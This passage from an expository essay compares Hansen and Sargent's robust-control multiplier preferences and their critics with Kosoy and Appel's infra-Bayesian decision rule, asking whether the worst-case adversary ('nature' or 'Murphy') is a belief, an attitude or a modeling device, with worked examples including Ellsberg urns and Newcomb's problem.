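The difference between the last two columns is awkward for the belief reading. An agent convinced that tails has a probability of 0.73 would value the bet at 0.27 and exchange it for a sure 0.3. So would an agent that expected a real opponent to bias the coin this far, because the agent would not receive the opponent's cost of biasing it. The robust agent would keep the bet, because its formula adds nature's cost to the expected payoff. Adding the cost makes sense if it measures how implausible a distribution is. On Strzalecki's interpretation, the agent considers many distributions plausible, but less so the further they are from its best guess.

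### The same choices without an adversary

A standard identity removes nature from the formula:

$$\min_{Q}\Big[E_Q[u(f)]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big]=-\theta\,\log E_P\!\left[e^{-u(f)/\theta}\right]$$

To see why it holds, let *Z* be the expectation on the right, and let *Q\** be the distribution that multiplies each *P*(*s*) by *e*^(−*u*(*f*(*s*))/*θ*) and divides by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting *Q\** into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every *Q*,

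$$E_Q[u(f)]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=-\theta\log Z+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)$$

Only the last term depends on *Q*. It is never negative and is zero only when *Q* equals *Q\**, so *Q\** is nature's best choice and −*θ* log *Z* is the minimum. For the coin, *Z* is (1 + *e*^(−1))/2, or 0.684. The minimum is −log 0.684 = 0.38, and the probability of tails under *Q\** is 0.5/0.684 = 0.73.

The right-hand side of the identity contains only *P*. An agent who fully trusts that the coin is fair could rank acts by it if the agent's utility function were −*e*^(−*u*/*θ*) instead of *u*. This function bends more sharply than *u*, so the agent is more averse to risk. The agent also finds the bet on heads as good as a sure 0.38, but never uses the number 0.73. As Strzalecki notes, the two agents agree on every bet whose outcome depends only on events without announced odds, so such bets cannot distinguish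 them.

Bets with known odds can separate the two agents. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. The agent that is only more risk-averse, and thinks both colours equally likely in the second urn, values bets on the two urns equally. The multiplier agent does not doubt the odds the experimenter announces, so it values a bet on the first urn at 0.5 and the same bet on the second at 0.38. Strzalecki shows how an experimenter could measure *θ* this way with money prizes. The experimenter first infers the agent's ordinary risk aversion from the sum it finds as good as a bet on the first urn, then infers *θ* from the lower sum for the second urn.

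This test still does not detect an adversary. A third agent could make all the multiplier agent's choices while being certain that red and black are equally likely in the second urn. This agent dislikes variation more when it comes from an urn with undisclosed contents, so it averages utilities in the usual way for the first urn and applies the bent curve to the second. Strzalecki proves that multiplier preferences are exactly the preferences that fit both a game against a nature that is penalized for changing the probabilities and a single prior with an extra curve for one source of uncertainty.

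The proof also shows that relative entropy is special. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini had introduced a much wider class in 2006, called variational preferences, in which the cost can be almost any convex function *c*(*Q*) that is zero somewhere:

$$V(f)=\min_{Q}\Big[E_Q[u(f)]+c(Q)\Big]$$

Variational preferences reduce to maxmin expected utility if the cost is zero for every distribution in a set *C* and infinite outside it, and to ordinary expected utility if the cost is infinite everywhere except at one prior. Among variational preferences that measure the cost by a statistical distance from *P*, only those that use relative entropy can also be written without nature, by applying a curved function to utility and taking the expectation under a single prior.

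Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini obtained the wider class by weakening certainty-independence, the axiom about mixing acts with a constant act. Under their version, replacing one constant act with another must not change the ranking, but changing the proportions of the mixture may, so the size of the stakes can matter. With *θ* at 1, the multiplier agent values the bet on heads at 49 per cent of the prize when the prize is worth 0.1, 38 per cent when it is worth 1, and 7 per cent when it is worth 10. This resembles Ellsberg's subject, who would back his best guess for pennies but became careful when the stakes were important. Hansen and Sargent also used a version with a fixed limit on relative entropy instead of a penalty, which is a form of maxmin and makes the size of the stakes irrelevant. An agent that allows a relative entropy of up to 0.11 always gives tails a probability of 0.73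 and values the bet at 27 per cent of the prize.

Outside the laboratory, even the strength of the agent's caution can be hard to measure. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, an online lecture on work by Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini, considers a household that decides how much to save out of an uncertain income. The household saves more if it fears that its model of its income is wrong, and less if it is impatient. The two effects can cancel exactly, so a fearful, impatient household can have the same consumption and investment as a patient one that trusts its model. The three economists fitted their model to American data from 1970 to 1996 and could not determine from these data alone how much households feared errors in their models. Asset prices can help, since a fearful household demands a higher return for holding risky assets. But prices, too, only measure the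 size of the effect, because the problem with a malevolent second player and the problem of a more risk-averse agent have the same solution and, in the lecture's words, "differ only in interpretation".

### How hard the distortion would be to detect

If *θ* were very small, nature could replace the model with one that nobody familiar with the data would take seriously. Hansen and Sargent rule this out by asking how easily a statistician could tell the distorted model from the approximating one. Suppose one of the two models, chosen with equal probability, generated the data, and the statistician picks whichever makes the data more likely. The detection error probability is the chance that she picks the wrong one. It is 0.5 when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they differ more or as the data accumulate.

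After ten tosses of the coin, she would have about a 22 per cent chance of confusing a fair coin with one that lands tails 73 per cent of the time. After a hundred tosses the chance is below 1 per cent, so she should no longer guard against so large a bias. If she only wants protection against errors that she would miss a quarter of the time, then after a hundred tosses nature can set the probability of tails no higher than about 0.57. The corresponding *θ* is about 3.7, and the bet on heads is then worth 0.47.

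Hansen and Sargent applied the test to a small model of monetary policy by Laurence Ball, in which a central bank sets interest rates to limit swings in output and inflation. With 147 observations and a moderate setting of *θ*, the detection error probability was 0.25. They thought it reasonable for the bank to want protection against a distortion so hard to detect.

The test limits the adversary to distortions that are hard to detect in the data, but these need not be likely. If a hundred coin tosses cannot rule out a 57 per cent chance of tails, they may be equally compatible with a 57 per cent chance of heads. The agent guards against the first possibility because it has bet on heads. The data alone therefore cannot explain why it worries more about one error than the other.

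### What Hansen and Sargent say about the second agent

In their 2001 paper, Hansen and Sargent call the minimising agent "fictitious, a computational device" that helps the real decision maker find a robust rule. They apply it to Ball's model, where most of the losses under the ordinary policy, the one that is best if the model is correct, come from slow movements of output and inflation. The minimising agent exploits this by making shocks persist when the model treats them as independent from one period to the next. The bank's best response is to adjust interest rates more aggressively. The resulting policy performs somewhat worse than the ordinary one if Ball's model is right, but better if shocks persist in the way it guards against. The bank can learn from the weakness the agent finds without believing that anyone is trying to exploit it.

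The fear that leads the bank to use this device is meant to be real. In a 2005 interview with Evans and Honkapohja, Sargent described decision makers who doubt their own model, fear that a different one is producing the data, and still have to choose well. He thought this was why central banks were interested: "They distrust their models." Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010) also relates robust control to the preferences that economists use to express ambiguity aversion. These statements fit a reading in which the opponent is a modeling device and the agent's caution reflects an attitude toward ambiguity.

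Evans and Honkapohja also asked whether one could restate the theory in Bayesian terms, with a single prior. Sargent answered that this is possible after the fact, when an observer can find a distorted model that makes the agent's choices optimal. It is impossible beforehand, because the set of errors the agent fears is too large and he "will not or cannot tell you a prior" over it.

He added that agents with different interests then look as if they have different beliefs. Suppose two people agree that a coin is fair, but one holds a ticket that pays on heads and the other holds one that pays on tails. With *θ* at 1, the worst-case probability of tails is 0.73 for the first person and 0.27 for the second. An economist who read these numbers as opinions would conclude that the two disagree strongly about the coin. If they exchanged tickets, each would seem to change their mind without having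 learned anything.

Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023) separates two kinds of doubt that the earlier theory had treated as one. An agent may have a list of possible models and not know how likely each one is, which is doubt about a prior. Or it may suspect that every model on the list is wrong, which is doubt about the likelihood, the probabilities that a model assigns to outcomes. In Ellsberg's urn, each possible number of black balls is a model, so doubt about the prior concerns how many black balls there are. Even an agent who knew the exact contents could doubt the likelihood, because the balls might be badly mixed, making some easier to pick than others.

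The two kinds of doubt lead to different bets. If the agent trusts the draw and doubts only its prior over the contents, its doubt lowers the value of a bet on black but not of a bet on red. The multiplier rule then agrees with Klibanoff and colleagues' smooth model with exponential *φ* and *α* = 1/*θ*, and the agent makes Ellsberg's choices. But if the agent is sure there are 30 balls of each colour and distrusts the draw, nature can distort a bet on red as easily as a bet on black. With *θ* = 1, a bet on any of the three colours is worth about 0.24, so the agent has no reason to prefer red.

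Hansen and Sargent conclude that the axioms of Maccheroni and colleagues and of Strzalecki, as they interpret them, describe doubt about priors, not the fear of misspecified models that motivated their own work. They show that, with a suitable cost function, variational preferences can express either kind of doubt or both at once. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Marinacci and co-authors included both models and priors in a 2013 theory of choice, but Hansen and Sargent say they did not sharply separate the two kinds of doubt.

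The distinction also affects what an observer can learn about the agent's beliefs. Opening an urn settles a bet on its contents, but Hansen and Sargent are interested in statistical model parameters that stay hidden forever. Nobody can settle a bet on such a parameter, so an observer has less chance of checking what probabilities, if any, the agent assigns to its possible values.

### Sims on the implied prior

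Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), thought that the worst case deserved the same scrutiny as any other opinion. He described minimax methods as a shortcut for constructing a prior. A decision maker who has no time to work out her beliefs in full can compute the worst-case prior and ask whether it resembles anything she believes. If it obviously makes no sense, she should discard it, much as in the test credited to Good for Wald's least favourable priors. Sims still found the method useful because the computed prior may be close to her real opinion and yet imply a very different policy from the one she had in mind.

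In Ball's model, this would mean asking whether the bank thinks that shocks persist. If it does, it should put persistence into its model and doesn't need a malevolent agent. If it thinks persistence very unlikely, Sims would ask why it should guard against it. Hansen and Sargent can answer that the data do not rule persistence out and that the bank cannot list, let alone weigh, all the ways its model might fail. That explains why the bank has no complete prior, but the bank may still have an opinion about the particular failure it has just computed, and ignoring that opinion seems hard to justify.

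Sims also objected, more formally, that maxmin choices can violate Savage's sure-thing principle, and that an agent that applies the rule afresh to each choice may accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money for certain. Suppose a maxmin agent facing Ellsberg's urn owns one ticket that wins on black and another that wins on red or yellow, so that exactly one of them will win. Considering each ticket alone, the agent will pay a cent to exchange the first for a ticket on red and another cent to exchange the second for a ticket on black or yellow. Exactly one of the new tickets will win too, so the agent has paid two cents for nothing. An agent that valued its tickets together would refuse the exchanges.

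Strzalecki later answered part of this objection by showing that multiplier preferences are exactly the variational preferences that satisfy the sure-thing principle. A multiplier agent that starts from equal chances for the three colours, and doubts those chances directly, would not pay for either exchange. But the principle holds only for the events that nature can distort. An agent that trusts the draw but doubts the contents of the urn makes Ellsberg's choices, so it can still lose the two cents.

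Sims also objected to the choice of errors the models guarded against. He thought that economists understood two important matters poorly: whether inflation affects output in the long run, and how easily an economy could fall into a deflationary spiral that its central bank could not stop. The applications he reviewed assumed away the second by ignoring that interest rates cannot fall far below zero and that government budgets help determine prices. They then guarded carefully against errors in the coefficients of the remaining model. The word "robust" could therefore mislead a policymaker into neglecting the larger dangers. This complaint holds however one interprets the adversary, because an adversary that may only make small changes to a model will not reveal errors in the assumptions that everyone has agreed to leave alone.

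Sims also thought convenience was not a good enough reason to use minimax. Some economists had recommended it because it seemed easier than putting probabilities on different models. Sims replied that Glenn Rudebusch had already evaluated several kinds of model uncertainty with explicit probabilities, in models no smaller than those used for robust control. If that is right, a central bank could often do the Bayesian calculation directly.

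Sims was more willing to accept worst-case rules as a description of how the public behaves. He accepted that ordinary people take shortcuts, and gave the example of a consumer buying a washing machine, but he objected to recommending the same shortcuts to a central bank. If the theory describes the public correctly, though, their pessimism might also show up when someone asks them what they expect.

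### Pessimism in household forecasts

Bhandari, Borovička and Ho (2019), in *Survey data and subjective beliefs in business cycle models*, looked for evidence of the malevolent agent in the University of Michigan's surveys of American consumers. They compared the average forecast for the coming year with a statistical forecast made from past data, and called the difference a belief wedge. From 1982 to 2015, households overpredicted inflation by an average of 1.25 percentage points and unemployment by 0.58 points. Both wedges grew in recessions. The results were similar when they used professional economists' forecasts as the benchmark.

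Demographic groups that overpredict inflation more also tend to overpredict unemployment more, by about 0.15 points for each extra point by which they overpredict inflation. Bhandari and colleagues explain this by a general pessimism in which households give too much weight to futures that would be bad for them. Higher unemployment is obviously bad for households, and many people seem to think higher inflation is too. In a Bank of England survey, between 50 and 80 per cent of respondents said that faster price rises would weaken the British economy.

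In one business-cycle model, households and firms overweight bad futures according to the robust-control formula, except that their pessimism varies over time. Households act on these distorted probabilities and report them as forecasts. The worst-case distribution is therefore a belief in this model, even though the theory derives it from a fear of misspecification. When pessimism rises, households spend less, firms hire fewer workers and output falls. This helps the model match the large swings in unemployment that its rational-expectations version does not produce.

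Some of the model's predictions could have failed, because the same pessimism determines every forecast and the economists cannot adjust the inflation and unemployment errors separately. When they removed shocks to productivity, the model predicted that households would expect too little inflation instead of too much. With those shocks included, a bad future is one in which productivity is low and costs are high, and the model predicts the right sign for both errors. This is reasonably good evidence that a common pessimism affects the forecasts, but it does not show where the pessimism comes from. People who are gloomy about the economy, but not worried about errors in a model, could make the same forecasts.

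Hansen and Sargent's theory does not require an agent to report its worst case. An agent that fears error can protect itself and still give its best guess when asked for a forecast, just as a driver can wear a seat belt without expecting to crash. Suppose an experimenter pays people for accurate forecasts of the coin, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. A multiplier agent with no ticket on either side will report a probability of 1/2, because the penalty is then the same whichever way the coin lands and nature has nothing to exploit. An agent that believes tails has a probability of 0.73 will report 0.73. Answers to the Michigan survey are less revealing, because households have a great deal at stake in next year's economy and may report the outcome they are preparing for.

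Researchers have suggested that survey answers are cautious, mixing what people believe with what they fear. Adam, Matveev and Nagel tested this idea on forecasts of stock returns. If ambiguity aversion or a concern for robustness tilted people's answers, their forecasts should be too low. Instead, the forecasts were correct on average and often predictably too high. This counts against both the view that stock forecasts are cautious answers and the view that investors sincerely believe in a worst case. Households may be pessimistic about prices and jobs but not about shares, or the people who answer questions about shares may differ from the general public.

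Sargent's remark about different interests suggests a further test. On the worst-case account, the direction of a person's error should depend on what would hurt them. Someone with a large fixed-rate mortgage gains when prices and wages rise, so their worst case may include too little inflation. If they overpredict inflation as much as their neighbours without debts, and keep doing so after taking out the mortgage, their forecast looks more like an ordinary mistaken belief than a worst case. Bhandari and colleagues compared households by age, region, sex, income and education, and found larger errors among those with less income and schooling. These groups may be more exposed to a bad economy, which would fit the worst-case account, but they may also just know less about economic statistics.

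## What is Murphy in infra-Bayesianism?

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes online as Diffractor) introduced in August 2020, is a theory of agents that have to learn how the world works and can never describe all of it. In Hansen and Sargent's work, by contrast, a central bank has a model that it distrusts, and the adversary is penalized for moving away from that model. Infra-Bayesianism ranks an agent's options by their worst cases, and Murphy is Kosoy and Appel's name for whatever picks the worst case.

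### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

The theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act, receive rewards and learn from them. An environment gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. A policy specifies what the agent does after each history. The policy corresponds to the act in the earlier examples, and the environment corresponds to the state, except that an environment can involve chance.

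An ordinary Bayesian learner has a prior over environments, and its predictions become accurate in the long run if that prior includes the true environment. Learning theorists call this assumption realizability. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that it fails in the real world because the world is more complex than any agent in it and contains the agent, which cannot model itself perfectly. An agent that considers only environments simple enough for it to compute is in effect certain that the world is that simple. Kosoy called this certainty a "dogmatic belief" and said it was false.

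Other agents cause the same difficulty. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, imagine Alice and Bob playing a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false, and Bob's assumption about Alice can fail in the same way.

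Kosoy and Appel therefore let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In the interview, Kosoy gave the example of an infinite sequence of bits where every even bit is 0 and the odd bits are unspecified. This hypothesis is the set of all environments whose even bits are 0. It can be true even if the odd bits follow a pattern that no computer could calculate. The set must also be closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. Such sets come from the theory of imprecise probability, which also includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's sets of priors. Kosoy described the main novelty as connecting such sets with reinforcement learning.

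### The decision rule

Suppose the agent has hypotheses *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, each a set of environments, and gives hypothesis *Hᵢ* the prior weight *wᵢ*. The weights add up to 1. If *U* is the agent's utility, the score of a policy *π* is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\min_{e\in H_i}E_{\pi,e}[U]$$

and the agent chooses the policy with the highest score. For each hypothesis, Murphy looks at the policy and picks the environment in which it has the lowest expected utility. The agent then averages these worst cases, using its prior. With only one hypothesis, the rule is maxmin expected utility. If every hypothesis contains only one environment, Murphy has nothing to choose and the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

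Ellsberg's compromise between the best estimate and the worst case is an example of the same rule. One hypothesis says the urn holds exactly 30 black balls, and the other allows any number from 0 to 60. With a prize worth 6 and a weight of one quarter on the exact hypothesis, a bet on black scores 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.5, the same as in his illustration.

The prior does not take the theory outside maxmin altogether. Murphy's choices for the separate hypotheses, combined according to the prior, form a single mixed environment. Collecting all the mixtures that Murphy could produce gives one large set, and the lowest expected utility over that set is exactly *V(π)*. So an infra-Bayesian agent that fixes its policy in advance is a maxmin agent with a set built in a particular way. (Revising the hypotheses as evidence arrives requires some extra bookkeeping.)

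How the set of hypotheses is built determines how much the agent worries about remote dangers. Suppose a meteor might strike, and the agent can either work or spend the day saying goodbye to its friends. The table gives made-up utilities for both options, followed by their scores under two sets of hypotheses.

| | No meteor | Meteor | Score if a single hypothesis allows either | Score with 95% on "no meteor" and 5% on "either" |
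|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| say goodbye | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.95 |

If an agent's only hypothesis allows a meteor strike, the agent assumes Murphy will choose it and says goodbye instead of going to work. An agent that gives this hypothesis a weight of 5 percent still goes to work, even though it hasn't ruled out the meteor, because Murphy can choose the meteor only in that 5 percent of the calculation.

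### A hypothesis as a limit on Murphy

An agent with such a rule doesn't have to assume the worst about everything, because each hypothesis limits what Murphy may do. Hypotheses that set no limits often have no effect.

Suppose the agent guesses the bits in Kosoy's sequence, and its utility is the long-run share it guesses correctly. It does not randomise, so Murphy knows each guess in advance. The agent gives weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that all even bits are 0, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that the bits could be anything.

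| Policy | Worst case if even bits are 0 | Worst case if bits could be anything | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess 0 on every even bit | 1/2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| guess 1 on every even bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the second hypothesis, Murphy can make every guess wrong whatever the agent does, so this hypothesis adds the same amount to both scores. The agent therefore chooses as if it had only the first hypothesis, even though it gave the second much more weight. A hypothesis that guaranteed perfect happiness whatever the agent did would cancel out in the same way.

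Critics of worst-case rules often point out that we do not plan for having a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy answers that a hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent can learn that this hypothesis holds. On her account, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot know. This answers the example well, but what an agent can know depends on which hypotheses it started with. If none of them limits the chance of a stroke, the agent will treat strokes as under Murphy's control, even if a doctor could easily estimate the risk.

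### The guarantee

Why should an agent care about the worst environment in each set? Kosoy's main reason is that it lets her prove a guarantee. The clearest version is in the game that Kosoy and Pathak call a robust bandit. A learner repeatedly chooses among options, which they call arms, after the levers of slot machines. At the start, an adversary picks a true hypothesis *h\**, which assigns to each arm *x* a set of distributions *h\**(*x*). In every round the learner picks an arm, the adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set, and the learner sees an outcome *y* drawn from the distribution and receives a reward *r(x, y)*. The best that someone who knew *h\** could be sure of is an average of

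$$V^*=\max_x\;\min_{P\in h^*(x)}E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)]$$

per round. The learner's regret after *T* rounds is the amount by which its expected total reward falls short of this standard:

$$R_T=T\,V^*-E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\right]$$

Regret here compares the learner with someone who knows the limits on the adversary but not what the adversary will do within them. Savage's regret instead compares an act with the best act for the true state.

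Kosoy and Pathak describe a learner for one class of these games. Its regret grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, and it needs only a reasonable amount of computing time. If the regret were exactly √*T*, the learner would be 100 units short after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. In the long run, it earns an average of at least *V\** per round, or as close to it as we like.

Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a learner with low regret for every hypothesis also does well in environments that are not adversarial. Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment, and the learner's average reward will be close to or above the highest of their worst-case values. Suppose every bit in the sequence is 0. The hypothesis that the even bits are 0 is true and implies that half the guesses can be right. The hypothesis that all the bits are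 0 is also true and implies that every guess can be right, so a learner with low regret for both has to end up guessing nearly every bit correctly.

Scoring each hypothesis by its worst environment gives the agent a minimum value that is guaranteed in every environment in the set, whereas scoring by the best environment would give only the most it could hope for. The founders have also mentioned a theorem, unpublished at the time, that almost any guarantee one might want can be written as a worst-case problem of this kind. If so, Murphy is a general notation for stating guarantees, and we can't infer much about an agent's outlook from its designer's use of it.

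The guarantee is only about reward, so an agent can satisfy it without finding the pattern that the hypothesis describes, as long as it does well enough elsewhere. Suppose a bit is 1 if its position is divisible by some square number greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. Every fourth bit is then 1. An agent with low regret for the hypothesis that every fourth bit is 1 will get at least about a quarter of its guesses right. But it could achieve this by always guessing 0, which is right about 61 per cent of the time and wrong on every fourth bit.

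Some hypotheses also give the agent no useful guarantee. If Murphy chooses a coin's bias once and has to keep it, an agent that guesses the tosses can learn the bias from the results, but if Murphy can choose a new bias for every toss, the agent can't use earlier results to predict later ones. Kosoy's defence applies to classes of hypotheses that an agent can learn. It also assumes that the true environment belongs to at least one of the hypotheses, which are sets of environments. This assumption about the world is much weaker than assuming that the prior includes the exact true environment, but the agent or its designer could still be wrong about it.

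### Who or what people say Murphy is

In their original account, Kosoy and Appel used "Murphy" for whatever force picks the worst environment, and added that an agent that isn't facing an adversary will do better than its guaranteed minimum. Appel has since discouraged people from reasoning about Murphy as a character. He considers Murphy a personification of the minimum in the formula, useful for intuition, and recommends working with the formula directly. This is the plainest version of the view that Murphy is a modeling device. Kosoy's emphasis on guarantees also supports this view, though she gives the device a purpose, while Appel mostly warns against taking it literally.

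adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, explains the figure in much the same way. The agent has a set of possible worlds without probabilities for them, so nobody can promise that a policy will probably do well. According to adamShimi, "the only way to have a meaningful guarantee is to assume an adversarial setting". adamShimi also calls Kosoy and Appel "fundamentally pessimistic", as theoretical computer scientists, because they want worst-case guarantees. The pessimism here is a preference of the people proving the theorems. An engineer who tests a bridge with the heaviest possible load is pessimistic in this sense, and need not expect such a load to cross it.

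Some informal introductions go further and say that the agent assumes a malevolent deity controls its environment. The deity knows the agent's whole policy and wants the agent to do as badly as possible, but must obey certain laws, which the agent tries to learn. Taken literally, this is a belief in responsive hostility. It conflicts with Appel's account, even though both descriptions lead to the same choice of policy. The word "assume" may be part of the problem, because a mathematician can assume an adversary in order to prove that a policy will do well in every case, without the agent or the mathematician believing that the adversary exists.

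The two accounts lead to different predictions. In the sequence whose even bits are 0, an agent that believed in the deity would expect all its guesses about the odd bits to be wrong. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis leaves the odd bits open, so it includes environments in which all those guesses are right. If half the guesses turn out right, that is consistent with the hypothesis but not with a deity who could have made them all wrong. A believer could reply that some further law constrains the deity, but this would change the theory, while the infra-Bayesian hypothesis remains true without any change.

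Murphy could also stand for entropy, the tendency of things to become disordered. On this reading, the parts of the world that the agent doesn't control tend to go badly because there are many more ways for things to be broken than to work. This pessimism would be fixed, since disorder doesn't depend on anyone's plans. The reading explains why pessimism is often sensible, but it doesn't match the formula. Someone who guesses at random on a test with five options per question gets about 20 per cent right, whereas Murphy would make every answer wrong. When things are worse than random, as in a minefield left over from a war, some disorder might even help, but Murphy would keep the mines working.

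There is some support for the attitude reading too. Appel has compared guarding against the worst case to ordinary risk aversion. In the terms used here it is closer to ambiguity aversion, because the odds within a hypothesis are unknown. The caution has real effects on behaviour. Suppose another agent produces the odd bits, and we suspect that it chooses 1 about 60 per cent of the time. The infra-Bayesian agent can bet once, at even odds, that the next odd bit will be 1, winning or losing one unit. Under the 60 per cent hypothesis the bet is worth 0.2. Under the hypothesis that the odd bits could be anything, its worst case is −1. If *w* is the weight of the 60 per cent hypothesis, the agent should bet only if

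$$0.2\,w-(1-w)>0$$

which means that *w* has to be above 5/6. A Bayesian who replaced the open hypothesis with a fair coin would accept the bet for any positive *w*. So calling Murphy a device does not make the rule neutral about unknown odds. Someone who builds an agent this way gives it cautious habits, whether or not anyone involved dislikes ambiguity for its own sake.

The convex sets are easier to read as beliefs than the minimum is. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy described a convex set as "some property that you think the world might have", and the agent's prior gives a weight to each property. The agent can therefore have beliefs about what limits hold in the world without any belief about what happens within them.

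### Newcomb's problem

A puzzle about predictors tests the belief reading better, because Murphy does not represent anything hostile in it. Kosoy considers such puzzles a special case of non-realizability, because an agent cannot fully predict something that is predicting it.

In the version she described on the podcast, a powerful being called Omega lets a player take either box A alone or both box A and box B. Box B holds $1,000. Omega has already predicted the player's choice, and it never makes a mistake. It put $1,000,000 in box A if it predicted that the player would take only A, and left A empty if it predicted that the player would take both. People who take only A therefore leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both leave with $1,000. Yet the contents of A are already fixed when the player chooses, and whatever they are, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking A alone.

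We can treat Omega's two possible predictions as two environments and let Murphy choose between them. With utility measured in dollars, the payoffs are:

| Player's choice | Omega predicted A alone | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under plain worst-case choice, the player takes both boxes. Murphy can leave A empty whatever the player does, so the player can be sure only of the extra $1,000. But the table includes two cases that cannot occur if Omega is always right. In one, the player takes A alone after Omega predicted both, and in the other, the player takes both after Omega predicted A alone.

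Kosoy and Appel remove these cases with the "Nirvana trick", which assigns infinite reward to any case where the player's action contradicts the prediction. Murphy tries to minimize the player's reward, so it avoids these cases.

| Player's choice | Omega predicted A alone | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1,000,000 | unlimited | 1,000,000 |
| both boxes | unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000 |

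The player now takes A alone. The same method works for many other problems in which a predictor responds to the agent's policy. For every possible policy *π′*, let *e*(*π′*) be the environment in which the predictor expects *π′*. If acting differently from the prediction always brings an unlimited reward, then

$$\min_{\pi'}E_{\pi,e(\pi')}[U]=E_{\pi,e(\pi)}[U]$$

The left-hand side takes a minimum over all predictions, while the right-hand side includes only the correct one. Murphy's adversarial choice therefore only makes the prediction accurate. Omega has no ill will towards the player, and gives a million dollars to anyone it expects to take only A.

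An agent that believed a hostile opponent controlled box A would expect the box to be empty and take both boxes. The agent in the second table expects to find a million dollars. It believes that Omega's predictions are correct, but not that Omega is hostile. Omega's prediction depends on the agent's policy, as a responsive hostile opponent's choice would, but it is not chosen to harm the agent.

The unlimited reward for surprising Omega can be understood as a way of ruling that situation out. By a common convention in mathematics, the minimum of an empty set is infinite, so assigning a situation an unlimited reward is much like specifying that nothing can follow from it. Anyone who takes Murphy literally should also explain this reward. They would have to believe that a player who surprised Omega would enter endless bliss and that a malevolent being works to prevent this, but no one proposes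 that the agent has these beliefs.

We could also replace Murphy with a benevolent chooser who picks the best environment for the player, and make a false prediction bring an unlimited penalty instead of a reward. The best case for taking A alone is then $1,000,000, and the best case for taking both boxes is $1,000. The player makes the same choice as before, although the imaginary chooser has the opposite motive. This works for Newcomb's problem, but it would not give the guarantees that Kosoy wants when a hypothesis leaves something open, because the player could then get less than the best case.

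In counterfactual mugging, another problem Kosoy described, the predictor Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the player for $100. On tails, it pays $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that the player would have paid on heads. Refusing after heads saves the player $100, but the policy of paying has an expected value of $499,950 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100), while the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. If Murphy has to avoid false predictions, the agent gives the two policies these values and therefore pays.

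The trick works only if the player has some chance of exposing a false prediction. Suppose box A is transparent, and Omega fills it if Omega predicts that the player would take only A on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only A if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Murphy can choose an environment in which Omega wrongly predicts that the player would take both boxes either way. Box A is then empty, so the player takes both and gets $1,000. This is consistent with the prediction, so the player never gets the unlimited reward. The policy therefore scores 1,000, the same as always taking both boxes.

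A little noise solves this problem. If the contents of A are the opposite of what Omega intended one time in a hundred, every false prediction has some chance of being exposed. Even a small chance of an unlimited reward has unlimited expected value, so Murphy must again predict accurately. The best policy now scores 990,010, and always taking both boxes scores 11,000. Whether Murphy behaves like an honest predictor or an enemy can therefore depend on a detail of how we write down the problem, which is hard to reconcile with Murphy representing a fixed belief of the agent.

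### Nature, adversaries and laws in later work

The founders' later papers use more conventional names for Murphy. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) calls the opponent's strategies "nature policies". Appel and Kosoy also use "nature", and say the set of distributions for an action can be seen as a "menu of choices available to an adversarial environment". Kosoy and Pathak use "adversary". The mathematical role is the same in each case, since the opponent chooses from what the true hypothesis allows and the learner competes with the worst-case value.

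Infra-Bayesianism still uses the language of belief, but applies it to sets of distributions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* introduces closed, convex sets of this kind as a common way to represent beliefs. Appel and Kosoy call such a set an "imprecise belief" and define the expectation under it as the lowest expectation any member gives. The minimum is therefore part of their definition of expectation, and they do not need a separate opinion about what nature wants. One could object that this definition hides a choice to be cautious, since the same set could equally well be used with an average or a maximum.

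Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 series of introductory posts, outlines the theory in terms of "crisp causal laws", a "minimax decision rule" and "infra-regret". The word "law" helpfully draws attention to what a hypothesis rules out. But it also fits the story of Murphy as a deity who has to obey laws, so the new vocabulary does not settle how to interpret the minimum.

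Appel and Kosoy use the worst-case value as their standard for a technical reason. Work on learning against an adversary usually compares the learner with the best action in hindsight. But for some problems of the kind they study, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the number of steps, so no learner could do well. Measuring regret against the worst-case value gives a standard that a learner can meet. Choosing it for this reason does not imply anything about how likely the worst case is.

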